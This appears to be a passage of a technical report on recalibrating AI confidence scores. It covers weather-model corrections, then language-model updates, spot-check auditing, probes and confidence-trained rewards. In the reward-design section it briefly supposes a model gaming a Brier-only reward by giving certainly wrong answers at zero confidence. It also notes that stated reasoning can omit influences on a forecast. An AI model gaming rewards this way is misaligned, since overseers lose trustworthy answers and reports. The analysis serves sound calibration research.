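The two networks' success does not show that refitting was unnecessary, because none of the competing methods had been refitted either. The procedure is also slow to reveal a decline because it compares average scores since 2016. If a method led a rival by a constant margin for the five years before the 2021 upgrade, it would have to trail by more than twice that margin afterwards to lose its overall lead by June 2023. Anyone checking whether a correction still works after an upgrade should also look at the post-upgrade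 scores separately.

### Corrections for AI weather models

AI weather models, which learn from past weather instead of solving physical equations, also need statistical correction. ECMWF put its AI ensemble into operation on July 1, 2025, and still runs it alongside its physics-based ensemble. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared the two systems' wind-speed forecasts for 1 to 15 days ahead at 9,246 stations from July to November 2025.

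Before correction, the physics-based forecasts were substantially better than the AI model's at every lead time. Correction improved both systems and greatly reduced the gap, which remained significant mainly at short lead times. Comparing only the raw forecasts would therefore have exaggerated how much users of corrected forecasts would lose by switching to the AI model.

Kocsis and Baran had only five months of forecasts from the operational AI model, so they could not use a long archive. They discuss sliding windows and grouping similar stations so that each correction can draw on more cases from a shorter period. On most measures, a simple correction with four coefficients did better than a more flexible one, especially at short lead times.

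The AI model produces forecasts ten times faster than the physics-based one and uses about a thousandth of the energy, so its reforecasts should be much easier to produce. But an AI model has learned from decades of past weather, and its reforecasts for those years may look more accurate than its forecasts of new weather. A correction fitted to those reforecasts could then be too small. Reforecasts for dates after the training data would avoid this problem, but they cover a shorter period.

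Canada now corrects forecasts from a weather model that an AI model partly steers. The Meteorological Service of Canada (2026) scheduled the switch to this model for May 26, 2026, and gave users early access to the PROGNOS files in their new location. Until the switch, those files still held corrected forecasts from the old model, so users could check that their software would read the files but not how the new model would change the values.

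The service also found that its wind speed correction, a form of linear regression, performed poorly in moderate to strong winds. *RDPS PROGNOS wind update* (Edouard, 2026) announced that a method based on decision trees would replace it at the end of July. In tests, the new method had been the most promising remedy for stronger winds and had performed adequately in the other speed categories.

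## Recalibrating a language model's confidence after an update

A company that replaces its language model can recalibrate its confidence scores by running the new version on past cases with known outcomes and fitting a function that converts the new scores into the observed frequency of correct answers. This takes little computing, but the outcomes are harder to get because the company may never learn whether the answers it accepted without review were right.

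For the insurer with the claims model, the repair would go as follows:

1. Keep a set of past claims with the correct decision for each, including claims that the old model settled without review.
2. Run the new version on them with the prompt and settings that will be in service.
3. Fit the map from score to observed frequency on part of the set.
4. Set the new threshold from the mapped scores and the costs of errors and reviews.
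5. Measure the error rate above that threshold on claims that played no part in steps 3 and 4.

Step 5 matters because a flexible map also fits chance patterns. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) reports one test in which a map had a calibration error of zero on the cases it was fitted to and 0.108 on other cases. A company with few labeled cases can split them into five parts, fit the map on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing.

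### Three kinds of map

Temperature scaling needs the probability $p_i$ that the model gives to each possible answer. It raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature T above 1 makes the model less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. The top answer stays the same.

Logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling, needs only the score s. It changes the odds with two constants:

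$$\frac{q}{1-q} = e^a\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^b$$

With a = 0 and b = 0.5, a score of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1).

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. It starts from the observed accuracy at each score and averages neighbouring values that are out of order. Suppose answers scored 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 are right 60%, 50% and 90% of the time, with equally many answers at each score. The method then assigns a confidence of 55% to the first two groups and 90% to the third.

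### What a map cannot change

A strictly increasing map f leaves discrimination exactly as it was. Let $s_r$ be the score of a randomly chosen right answer and $s_w$ that of a randomly chosen wrong one. Since $f(s_r) > f(s_w)$ exactly when $s_r > s_w$, and ties remain ties,

$$P[f(s_r) > f(s_w)] + \tfrac{1}{2}P[f(s_r) = f(s_w)] = P[s_r > s_w] + \tfrac{1}{2}P[s_r = s_w]$$

and each side is an AUROC. For the same reason, a threshold of f(τ) on the mapped scores accepts the same answers as τ on the raw ones. A company that needs a single threshold could therefore skip the map and move the threshold directly. It needs the map if it wants to use the cost formula or compare scores from different sources.

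Logistic scaling is strictly increasing when b is positive, so it keeps cases in the same order. Isotonic regression can give the same score to cases with different raw scores. Temperature scaling can reorder cases when there are more than two options, because each case's new score depends on all its option probabilities. With T = 0.5, a case with probabilities 0.50, 0.50 and 0 keeps its top score of 0.50, while one with 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26 rises from 0.48 to 0.63 and overtakes it. This reordering is a side effect and may not improve the ranking.

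Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, split the expected squared error of a mapped score into three parts:

$$E\left[(y - f(s))^2\right] = \text{noise} + \text{hidden information} + E\left[(f(s) - P(\text{right} \mid s))^2\right]$$

The squared error of a confidence score has three parts. Noise is what nobody could predict from the question and answer. Hidden information is what a better predictor could learn from them but the score does not reflect. Calibration error comes from the gap between a score and the share of answers with that score that are right, and it is the only part a refit can reduce. In one example, a model gives every answer a score of 0.9, but only 80% of the answers are right, and the wrong ones all confuse minutes with hours. Changing the score to 0.8 makes calibration perfect but lowers the squared error only from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining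 0.16 is hidden information, because anyone who looked for time conversions could find every error.

When a confidence score carries almost no information about which answers are right, a refit can remove the harm from overconfidence but achieve little else. *BAS* (2026) proposes a measure that gives a right answer its confidence s and a wrong one s + ln(1 − s), which is about −3.6 at a confidence of 0.99. Declining every question scores 0. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, five models that got between 8.5% and 20% of the questions right scored between −3.86 and −0.66. Refitting with isotonic regression cut their expected calibration error (ECE) from between 0.61 and 0.89 to 0.06 or less, but raised their scores on the new measure only to between 0 and 0.026. A model that reported its overall success rate a for every answer would have an expected score of a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a),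 which is between 0.004 and 0.021 for these models, so the refitted confidence scores were about as useful as a constant.

### Separate maps for separate kinds of case

A single map can make calibration worse if the model is overconfident on some kinds of case and underconfident on others. Khan and Misri tested Laya, an open model that chooses from a list of options and returns a probability for each. They used 1,065 questions, mostly about customer support messages. Another language model wrote and labelled the questions, so an "error" here means that Laya disagreed with that model's label.

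Laya was overconfident by 22 points on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 5 points on questions with three to five. These errors partly cancelled out, so its overall expected calibration error (ECE) looked acceptable at 0.073. Using one temperature for all questions raised the ECE to 0.173, while using a separate temperature for each type of question lowered it to 0.039.

Khan and Misri then chose thresholds on four fifths of the questions, aiming for a 10% error rate among accepted answers, and tested them on the rest.

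| Method | Answers accepted | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, original scores | 6.9% | 13.0% |
| One threshold, scores refitted by question type | 46.3% | 10.5% |
| A threshold for each question type, original scores | 45.4% | 10.3% |

Most of the gain came from treating the question types separately, and setting a separate threshold for each type achieved this without refitting the scores. Errors still exceeded the 10% target in all ten random splits of the data with the refitted scores, and in six with the separate thresholds.

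The same researchers repeated the refit on 33 versions of the model, 30 of which they had trained themselves. The refit improved calibration in 31 versions when the fitting and test questions came from the same mixture, but in only 21 when they held out one of the seven question sets. The second figure is a better guide to new cases. The corrections also differed between versions. On twelve-option questions, the original needed a temperature of about 4.2, while 30 of the 33 versions needed one between 0.8 and 1.25. On questions with three to five options, the original was underconfident, but all the retrained versions with enough data were overconfident, so reusing the original's correction would have made them more overconfident.

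Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), researchers set a threshold to keep errors among accepted answers below 10%. The error rate was 7.8% with a more formal prompt and 20.3% when they asked the model to reason step by step.

If a method of estimating confidence worked across model versions, a company would not have to refit it after each update. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, looked for such a method using copies of three open models saved at successive points in their training. A later copy can correctly answer most of the questions that an early copy could, so an outdated method can appear to work. They therefore also tested methods on only the questions that one copy answered correctly and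 another got wrong.

For one model on quiz-show questions, a method based on how strongly the model favoured its answer over alternatives had an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.890 for a method trained on the later copies of the model. On the questions where the copies differed, the first method scored 0.760 and the second 0.825. Methods trained only on earlier copies also did worse than the second method on these questions. Training on several copies at once helped, which suggests that a company should keep labelled results from more than one past version. The test covered factual recall during initial training, so it provides little evidence about changes in post-training.

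### How many labels the repair needs

Simple recalibration maps can be fitted with few labels. In Khan and Misri's tests, temperature scaling came close to its best result with 10 labelled questions of each type. Logistic scaling needed about 20 to become comparably good, and isotonic regression needed about 80. With 40 or more labels per type, logistic scaling did better than temperature scaling.

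*Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) reports similar results from a small test by the consultancy Verne of Jev, a commercial model that also chooses from a list of options. Answers with a confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. Fitting one temperature to 50 labels cut the typical ECE on other messages from 0.092 to 0.059, and using 400 labels cut it only to 0.058. For 6.2% of the messages, Jev gave the correct category a probability of exactly zero, which no temperature can raise.

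*Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026), a larger academic study of the same model, gives better evidence. Rafe and Das had Jev answer questions about Texas police crash reports, such as whether a driver had fallen asleep, and compared its probabilities with 2,416 human judgments. Refitting reduced the calibration error by a factor of 3.3 on reports left out of the fit. As Islam points out, Jev's probabilities were not extreme enough on the crash reports but were too high on the banking messages, so a correction fitted to one task would have worsened calibration on the other. Rafe and Das also ran two leading language models on the same reports, and one needed no correction.

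Jev gave probabilities in steps of 0.01 and never returned zero in 2.4 million answers, so its lowest probability was 0.01. Its average probability was therefore too high for anything that occurs in fewer than one report in a hundred. A recalibration map can replace 0.01 with the correct frequency, but it cannot rank the many reports that share that value.

Checking that a threshold still works takes many more labels than fitting a temperature. If 90% of n labelled answers in a score band are right, the standard error is

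$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{n}}$$

or 3 percentage points for n = 100. The true rate could then easily be anywhere from 84% to 96%. To detect a fall from $p_0$ to $p_1$, a company needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2$$

labels in that band. The constant 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real fall, which statisticians call 80% power. For a fall from 90% to 85%, n is about 315. A fall from 95% to 90% takes about 185 labels, but one from 99% to 98%, which also doubles the error rate, takes about 980.

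The formula assumes that the company knows the old rate exactly. If the company has to estimate both rates from separate samples, it needs about 685 labels for each version to detect the fall from 90% to 85%. It needs fewer if it runs both versions on the same cases. Suppose that, among the cases both versions accept, the new version gets 7% wrong that the old version got right, and corrects 2% that the old version got wrong. About 280 labelled cases are then enough. The company can also reduce labelling by scoring unlabelled cases first and having people judge only those in the confidence band it is checking.

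### Where the weather comparison fails

Rerunning old cases is much easier for a language model than for a weather model, whose reforecasts use computing power that daily forecasts also need. Rafe and Das paid $30.22 to have Jev, a decision model, answer 27 questions about each of 195,857 reports, or 15 cents per thousand reports. Islam cites a comparison in which language models cost a median of 44 times as much as a decision model like Jev. At that ratio, rerunning 1,000 reports would cost about $7. Human labels are the larger expense. Coders made 5,024 judgments for the crash study at a median of 7.4 seconds each, or roughly ten hours at that pace, and labeling insurance claims would take far longer.

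The comparison is weaker for outcomes, because a weather service learns the actual temperature whatever it forecast, while a company learns the right answer mainly for the cases it sends to reviewers. In the earlier example of an upgrade on 1,000 cases, reviewers saw 135 errors with the old version and only 60 with the new one. The upgrade would look like a large improvement in the company's records, although the number of errors that nobody reviewed had more than doubled.

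A calibration map fitted only to reviewed cases has no labels from above the review threshold, where the company most needs to know how often the model is right. Isotonic regression usually gives every accepted answer the calibrated value of the highest reviewed score, and logistic scaling extends its curve above the threshold without any evidence.

The remedy is to have people also check a random sample of the accepted cases. If they check 5%, each checked case stands for 20. In the example, reviewers would check about 42 of the 850 accepted answers and find about four errors, which suggests roughly 80 in total. That estimate would typically be off by about 40. Collecting 315 labels at this rate would take 6,300 accepted cases, so it makes sense to check a larger share just after an update and a smaller share later.

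Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, turned such spot checks into a rule for adjusting the threshold. People review every case below the threshold and a random share γ of the cases above it. The goal is to let only a share α of the model's errors go unreviewed. (In the example, the upgrade raised this share from 21% to 59%.) Whenever a reviewer finds an error, the threshold τ changes to

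$$\tau + \eta\,\frac{1 - \pi - \alpha}{\pi}$$

where π is the probability with which that case went to review, and η sets the size of the steps. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and η = 0.01, an error found below the threshold lowers it by 0.001. An error found in a spot check raises it by 0.17, because it stands for many that nobody saw.

Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of unreviewed errors differs from α by at most

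$$\frac{1/\eta + 1/\gamma}{\text{expected number of errors by the model}}$$

With the values above, the difference is at most 5 points once the model has made 2,400 errors. This holds even if the scores are useless or the model changes, as long as reviewers are always right. But it applies to the average over the whole period, so an update could still cause a bad month. A version of the method also refits the scores as reviews come in, counting each spot-checked case 1/γ times. It has the same guarantee and required fewer reviews in most experiments, but none of the experiments included a model update.

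Old cases can also give a company misleading results if the new model was trained on them. Suppose the new version is right 85% of the time on new cases in some score band, but has memorised 20% of the test cases. On the test set it will be right 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 85% = 88% of the time. The map will then be 3 points too high, and labelling more of the old cases will not correct it. Adding recent cases, which the developer could not have used for training, at least lets the company see the gap.

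### Refitting without new labels

Dey and colleagues tried to fit a map for new kinds of question without knowing the correct answers. They trained a separate predictor, called a probe, on labelled questions to judge whether an answer was right. They then ran it on unlabelled questions of the new kind and used isotonic regression to fit the original score to the probe's judgments. The map can still be accurate if the probe is wrong about individual answers, as long as its errors average out at each score. If the probe is always 8 points too high, the map will also be 8 points too high, and adding more questions won't correct it.

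Researchers tested two small models, each under a change of difficulty, of task and of subject. The new map lowered the squared error by between 4.9% and 16.4% compared with a map fitted to the old labels. Using the probe directly worked even better in all six cases, because the probe had information that the original score lacked. The models did not change, so the results only suggest how the method might work after an update. On harder mathematics problems, a refit of this kind clearly helped one model but not the other.

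Better scores did not always lead to better decisions. When a review cost a tenth as much as an error, the rule was to accept answers scoring 0.9 or more. For one model, refitting lowered the highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, and the share of accepted answers fell from 73.0% to zero. Isotonic regression gives many answers the same score, so they can all cross the threshold together. Before using a new calibration map, a company should therefore check how many cases it would send to review.

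### Stated confidence in screening research papers

Researchers compiling a systematic review may have to read thousands of abstracts to find a few dozen relevant studies. Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, had language models decide whether to include each abstract and state their confidence. They tested eight models on a review with 821 abstracts and most of those models on another with 7,741. The models' expected calibration error (ECE), measured against human decisions about which studies to read in full, ranged from 0.05 to 0.51 in the smaller review and from 0.06 to 0.68 in the larger one.

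The researchers conclude that stated confidence was poorly calibrated, but some of the figures are hard to interpret. In the larger review, GPT-4o mini agreed with the final human selection on 82% of the abstracts, yet its ECE for that selection was 0.79. If ECE compared confidence with correctness, the model would have had to state very low confidence in decisions that were mostly right. The calculation probably compared confidence with whether humans included the study, so a confident and correct exclusion would count as a calibration error.

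A model with a low ECE can still be unsafe to use. In the larger review, GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.06 but found only 138 of the 659 studies that people had chosen to read in full. Excluding every abstract would have matched the human decision 91% of the time. When the cases that matter are rare, a company needs to check separately how many of them the model misses.

Having a second model check the first one's decisions, and averaging their confidence, gave much better figures. For Grok 4 Fast and GPT-5 nano in the larger review, the ECE fell from 0.23 and 0.35 for the models alone to between 0.05 and 0.08, and the Brier score fell from 0.27 and 0.30 to between 0.08 and 0.09. But if the outcome was inclusion, giving every abstract an 8.5% chance would have produced a Brier score of 0.078, so the averaged confidence was no better as a probability than a constant.

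### Confidence from clinicians' past rulings

A company can also replace the model's stated confidence with a record of how often people have overruled it on similar cases. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) did this for cancer treatment histories in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*. GPT-5 mini had to decide whether each change of drugs began a new line of therapy (a distinct stage of treatment). The answer often depends on why a doctor changed the drugs, and the records may not include the reason.

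The method groups similar changes, such as adding a drug or restarting the same ones. Suppose clinicians have ruled on n of the model's calls of one type and overturned e of them. The estimated chance that the next such call is wrong is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{e + 4\pi}{n + 4}$$

where π is now a starting estimate based on how consistently clinicians decide that type of change. If they have overturned 1 of 10 calls and π is 0.2, the result is 1.8/14, or 13%. A patient's score is the product of the chances that each call is right, so five such calls give a score of about 0.50. Clinicians review the patients with the lowest scores first, and their rulings update the estimates.

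Oni and colleagues simulated this process with existing rulings on 136 patients. They measured how many patients clinicians would have to review before only 5% of the whole group had an uncorrected error.

| Order of review | Share of patients reviewed |
|---|---|
| Random | 81.9% |
| Lowest stated confidence first | 62.2% |
| Least support from past rulings first | 44.6% |
| Only patients with errors (ideal) | 29.8% |

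The model had rated 96% of its calls at 8 or more out of 10, so its stated confidence was of little use for choosing whom to review. The new scores also had a lower ECE, 0.058 compared with 0.278 for the stated confidence. Recalibrating the stated confidence could have reduced its ECE, but applying a single increasing function to it could not have added the information from the rulings about which types of change the model tended to get wrong. For example, restarting the same drugs accounted for 6% of changes but 23% of the model's errors.

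The simulation used 100 overlapping samples from the same 136 patients, so the gain could be larger or smaller elsewhere. The method also does not randomly check high-scoring patients. In this test it overestimated the remaining error, giving an estimate of 5% when the true figure was 2.1%.

When the model changes, the clinicians' rulings remain valid, but the count of overturned calls becomes outdated. Researchers could update the count by running the new version on the treatment changes that clinicians have already judged. The method normally includes those rulings in the prompt as examples, but researchers would have to leave them out of this test so that the model couldn't copy the answers.

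## When a model's stated confidence departs from its internal confidence

Recalibration cannot add information that a confidence score lacks, but the model may contain that information. A model can write "95%" next to an answer while its token probabilities, repeated attempts or activations indicate much more doubt. A deployer could then get a better score from one of those signals, or a developer could train the model to state a confidence that matches it.

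### Faithfulness and calibration

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call stated confidence faithful when it matches the model's internal state, which they define as how likely the model is to give conflicting answers if asked the question again. If s(x) is the stated confidence for question x and c(x) is the internal confidence, stated confidence is faithful when s(x) = c(x) for every x. Calibration instead compares stated confidence with how often the answers are correct.

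Faithfulness applies to each answer separately, while calibration applies only to groups of answers. Stated confidence can have either property without the other. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Its internal confidence is 0.9 on 50 of them, and it gets 35 right. Its internal confidence is 0.5 on the other 50, and it gets 25 right.

| | Stated on the first 50 (70% right) | Stated on the other 50 (50% right) | ECE | AUROC |
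|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful report | 90% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Calibrated report | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.50 |

The faithful report is overconfident, but a recalibration map could turn its 90% into 70%. The calibrated report, like Model A in the first section, is useless for choosing which answers to review. The faithful report is better for a deployer here, but only because the internal confidence separates right answers from wrong ones to some degree.

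Yona and colleagues argue that faithfulness is the more attainable goal, since it requires a model only to report its own state, not to detect every error. A perfectly faithful model can still give the same wrong answer every time and state high confidence in it.

### How closely the two kinds of confidence agree

In their study of 30 open models, Zhang and colleagues also compared each model's stated confidence with the probability it gave to the option it chose. Across individual answers, the average correlation was 0.135, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was 0.48 when they first averaged both kinds of confidence over each combination of task, model and prompt. Averaging therefore makes the two look much more closely related than they are on the single cases that a review queue has to handle.

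The link is weak partly because many models gave nearly every answer a score close to the top of the ten-point scale. If a model writes 9 whether its internal confidence is 0.6 or 0.95, a reviewer can't tell the two cases apart from the score. Scores that were more spread out rose and fell more closely with internal confidence, but their values tended to be further from it. Stated confidence was still useful in a small test with GPT-4.1 nano, in which Zhang and colleagues took a vote among 16 answers to each question. Weighting each vote by its stated confidence raised accuracy from 73.1% to 78.3%.

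The correlation between stated and internal confidence fell from 0.340 in Qwen2.5 to 0.218 in Qwen3, but rose from 0.057 in Llama 3 to 0.126 in Llama 3.1. The expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence barely changed between the two Qwen versions, so a deployer who compared only ECE would have missed the drop in correlation.

Remarks unrelated to the question can also change a model's stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues added short cues before the questions they gave to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some cues praised the model's last answer, some criticised it, and some were nonsense, such as a remark about discussing philosophy with a toaster.

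| Cue | Mean stated confidence (out of 10) | Correlation with internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |

Even criticism raised the scores, and every kind of cue weakened their link to internal confidence. Telling the models to report their final-layer probabilities had no significant effect on either measure. The shifts are small, but they can matter where many scores lie close to the threshold. Letters from an insurer's customers may well contain praise or complaints.

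### Two readouts of one internal state

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether internal and stated confidence influence what a model does. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each. They recorded the token probability of each answer, corrected by temperature scaling on other questions. In a separate call, they showed the model its answer and had it pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Then they asked the questions again with a fifth option, declining to answer.

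Stated confidence and corrected token confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and stated confidence was the poorer guide to which answers were right. Yet in all four models, each measure helped predict when the model would decline to answer, even after accounting for the other.

To test whether confidence affects which questions Gemma declines, Kumaran and colleagues used a technique called steering. They calculated the average difference between Gemma's activations on high-confidence and low-confidence answers, then added or subtracted that difference while Gemma worked on 500 other questions. Gemma declined 66.5% of the questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. About two thirds of the effect came from changes in confidence, and about a quarter from changes in how Gemma acted on a given level of confidence.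 A model update could alter the model's confidence or how it acts on it, and a deployer who only counts escalations could not tell which had changed.

The researchers also trained probes, simple predictors that take a model's activations as input. Activations just before Gemma's answer explained 58% of the variation in token confidence and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. Neither score added appreciable information to what the activations already contained. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that each score reflects only part of a richer internal state.

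Gemma's activations contained more information about its confidence than about whether its answer was right. Using them to predict correctness gave an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for token confidence. Both figures are specific to Gemma, and GPT-4o's token confidence reached 0.90 on the same kind of question.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, examined how activations encode the two signals. They used linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations h:

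$$\hat{c} = w \cdot h + b$$

The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations. One probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another predicted the confidence it would state. The cosine of the angle between their directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{w_{\text{accuracy}} \cdot w_{\text{stated}}}{|w_{\text{accuracy}}|\,|w_{\text{stated}}|}$$

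In Qwen2.5-7B, one probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions and the other explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence, but the cosine similarity between their weights stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two probes can have very different weights and still draw on overlapping information, so Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each signal. The average angle between the sets was 76° to 80°, about the same as between random sets. This fits the view that the model computes a usable estimate of its accuracy but largely fails to use it when writing a confidence score.

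The relation also depended on the prompt. With a different way of measuring the directions, the cosine reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a confidence rating and −0.63 when it also asked for a solution. Miao and Ungar attribute this to interference from reasoning. But the combined prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem may be enough to change the relation.

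Miao and Ungar then used steering to make stated confidence match the accuracy probe's estimate. On mathematics problems, this cut the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. The method averages 50 steered replies per question and already requires the probe's estimate, so a deployer might as well use it directly.

### What a probe adds to stated confidence

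Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, compared probes with stated confidence on questions about news events, such as where a court hearing would take place. Their main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B further trained in forecasting. They also tested two general models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. They trained each probe on forecasts with known outcomes to predict whether an answer was right, without changing the model.

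| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.758 | 0.756 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence but no better at separating right forecasts from wrong ones. Forecasts stated at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 75% came true 44% of the time. A recalibration map could have corrected this overconfidence without access to activations. The researchers compared the probe with raw stated confidence on these questions, so part of its advantage came from being trained on outcomes, unlike the stated scores.

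The probes for the GLM models ranked answers better, which no recalibration map could have achieved. Part of this gain may have come from reasoning text that already contained a draft answer or a stated probability. With those cases excluded, the probe's AUROC was still 0.110 higher for GLM-4.5-Air, but for GLM-4.7-Flash the difference shrank to 0.055 and was no longer statistically significant.

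The Eternis-Forecaster probe remained better calibrated than stated confidence on questions from two other news sources, but its calibration was worse than on familiar questions. On sports questions, its ECE was 0.064, compared with 0.089 for stated confidence. On Al Jazeera questions, its ECE was 0.140, compared with 0.178 for stated confidence and about three times the probe's ECE on familiar questions.

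Probes also detected influences that the model's written reasoning left out. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the prompt. In 460 cases this moved the stated forecast by more than 5 percentage points, but in 107 of those the reasoning did not change beyond ordinary random variation. In 78.5% of those 107 cases, a probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have seen no sign that the article mattered.

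### Internal signals can be wrong too

Internal confidence can also be misleading, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge about their own measure. One of their tasks was to identify which of four misspelled film or band names was a joke. Stated and internal confidence agreed comparatively well on this task, perhaps because both depended on how familiar a name looked, but accuracy was low. Agreement between the two is weak evidence that an answer is correct if both are subject to the same error.

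Switching from stated confidence to an internal signal can make calibration worse. In Miao and Ungar's mathematics test, token probabilities had an ECE of 0.68 or more for all three models, at least twice that of stated confidence. Token probabilities did better than stated confidence in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), which tested seven models on general-knowledge questions in African languages, but they were still very poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.429 compared with 0.561. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) suggests that post-training can improve how a model expresses confidence while distorting its internal calibration.

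Yona and colleagues doubt that any internal signal can fully separate right answers from wrong ones on factual questions. In the studies they reviewed, AUROC was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that got 25% of questions wrong. Reducing its error rate to 5% required withholding 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, that share was about 28%, and it dropped below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. With human review, someone would have to check the withheld answers, but the right ones would not be lost.

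Other researchers think that models encode the truth and that better probes will find it. Yona and colleagues reply that existing probes generalise poorly to new kinds of question, and that models make some errors with high internal confidence. The measurements so far don't settle the matter. The best probe in a study of Gemma 3 4B, described below, had an AUROC of 0.84, while activations of the much larger Gemma 3 27B gave Kumaran and colleagues only 0.59. The two studies used different questions, and the Gemma 3 4B probe used activations from the end of the answer, while Kumaran and colleagues used activations from before it. Deployers would have to test a probe on their own cases before preferring it to stated confidence.

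### Whether a probe survives an update

A probe's weights fit the activations of one version of a model. In a model with only two activations, where the first rises when an answer is likely to be right, the fitted weights would be (1, 0). If retraining moves that signal to the second activation, the new version contains as much information as the old one, but the old probe still measures the first activation, which is now unrelated to whether the answer is right. Recalibrating the probe's output would not help, because the probe needs new weights. If the new version has a different number of activations per layer, the old probe will not run.

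In a related test, Miao and Ungar took the steering directions for stated confidence from three base models and applied them to the post-trained versions of the same models. The directions still worked. In the post-trained Qwen2.5-7B, mean stated confidence was 88.4% without steering and ranged from 38.6% to 98.6% with it, depending on the push. But the effect was uneven. In the post-trained Llama, a push of −0.25 lowered mean confidence from 87.8% to 85.8%, while a push of −0.50 lowered it to 39.2%. The test shows only that an old direction can still change what the model writes. A probe for accuracy must meet a stricter requirement, because it has to read the right value from every case.

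Sarfati and colleagues fitted separate probes to Qwen3-8B before and after one round of extra training, and the probes they selected read different layers, 18 and 21. They caution that their results do not show the signal for correctness stays the same through training. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues compared successive training copies, as described in the previous section, and found that confidence methods fitted only to earlier copies did worse on the questions where the copies differed.

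It is safest to assume that each update requires a new probe. Training each GLM probe used 11,835 answers to 3,945 questions with known outcomes, whereas temperature scaling came close to its best result with ten labels per question type. Access is a larger obstacle, because most customers of commercial models cannot read activations. A vendor could fit the probe and return its score with each answer, but customers would still have to check that score after every update, as they would any other confidence score.

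### Training the report itself

A developer can instead train a model to write better confidence scores, which customers can then read as ordinary text. One approach adds a scoring rule to the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s the stated confidence. A simple version of the reward is

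$$R = y + 1 - (s - y)^2$$

The last term is the Brier penalty. If the answer has probability p of being right, that penalty is smallest on average when the model states s = p, as the first section showed, and the expected reward is then p + 1 − p(1 − p) = 1 + p². The model gains both from reporting honestly and from being right more often. Without the first term, y, the best expected reward would be 1 − p(1 − p), which is 1 both when p = 1 and when p = 0. A model could then get the maximum reward by giving answers that are certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in them. Honest reporting maximizes the reward only if nothing else rewards high stated confidence, and the next section describes a case where something does.

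In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate its chance of solving the problem, so the training target for the early score is the share of its attempts at that problem that succeed. The target for the late score is whether the answer just given is right. If six of eight attempts succeed, the early score has a target of 0.75 in all eight, while the late score has a target of 1 in the six successes and 0 in the two failures. Without such training, reasoning may barely affect the stated confidence. Sarfati and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model stated nearly the same confidence whether or not it had reasoned first.

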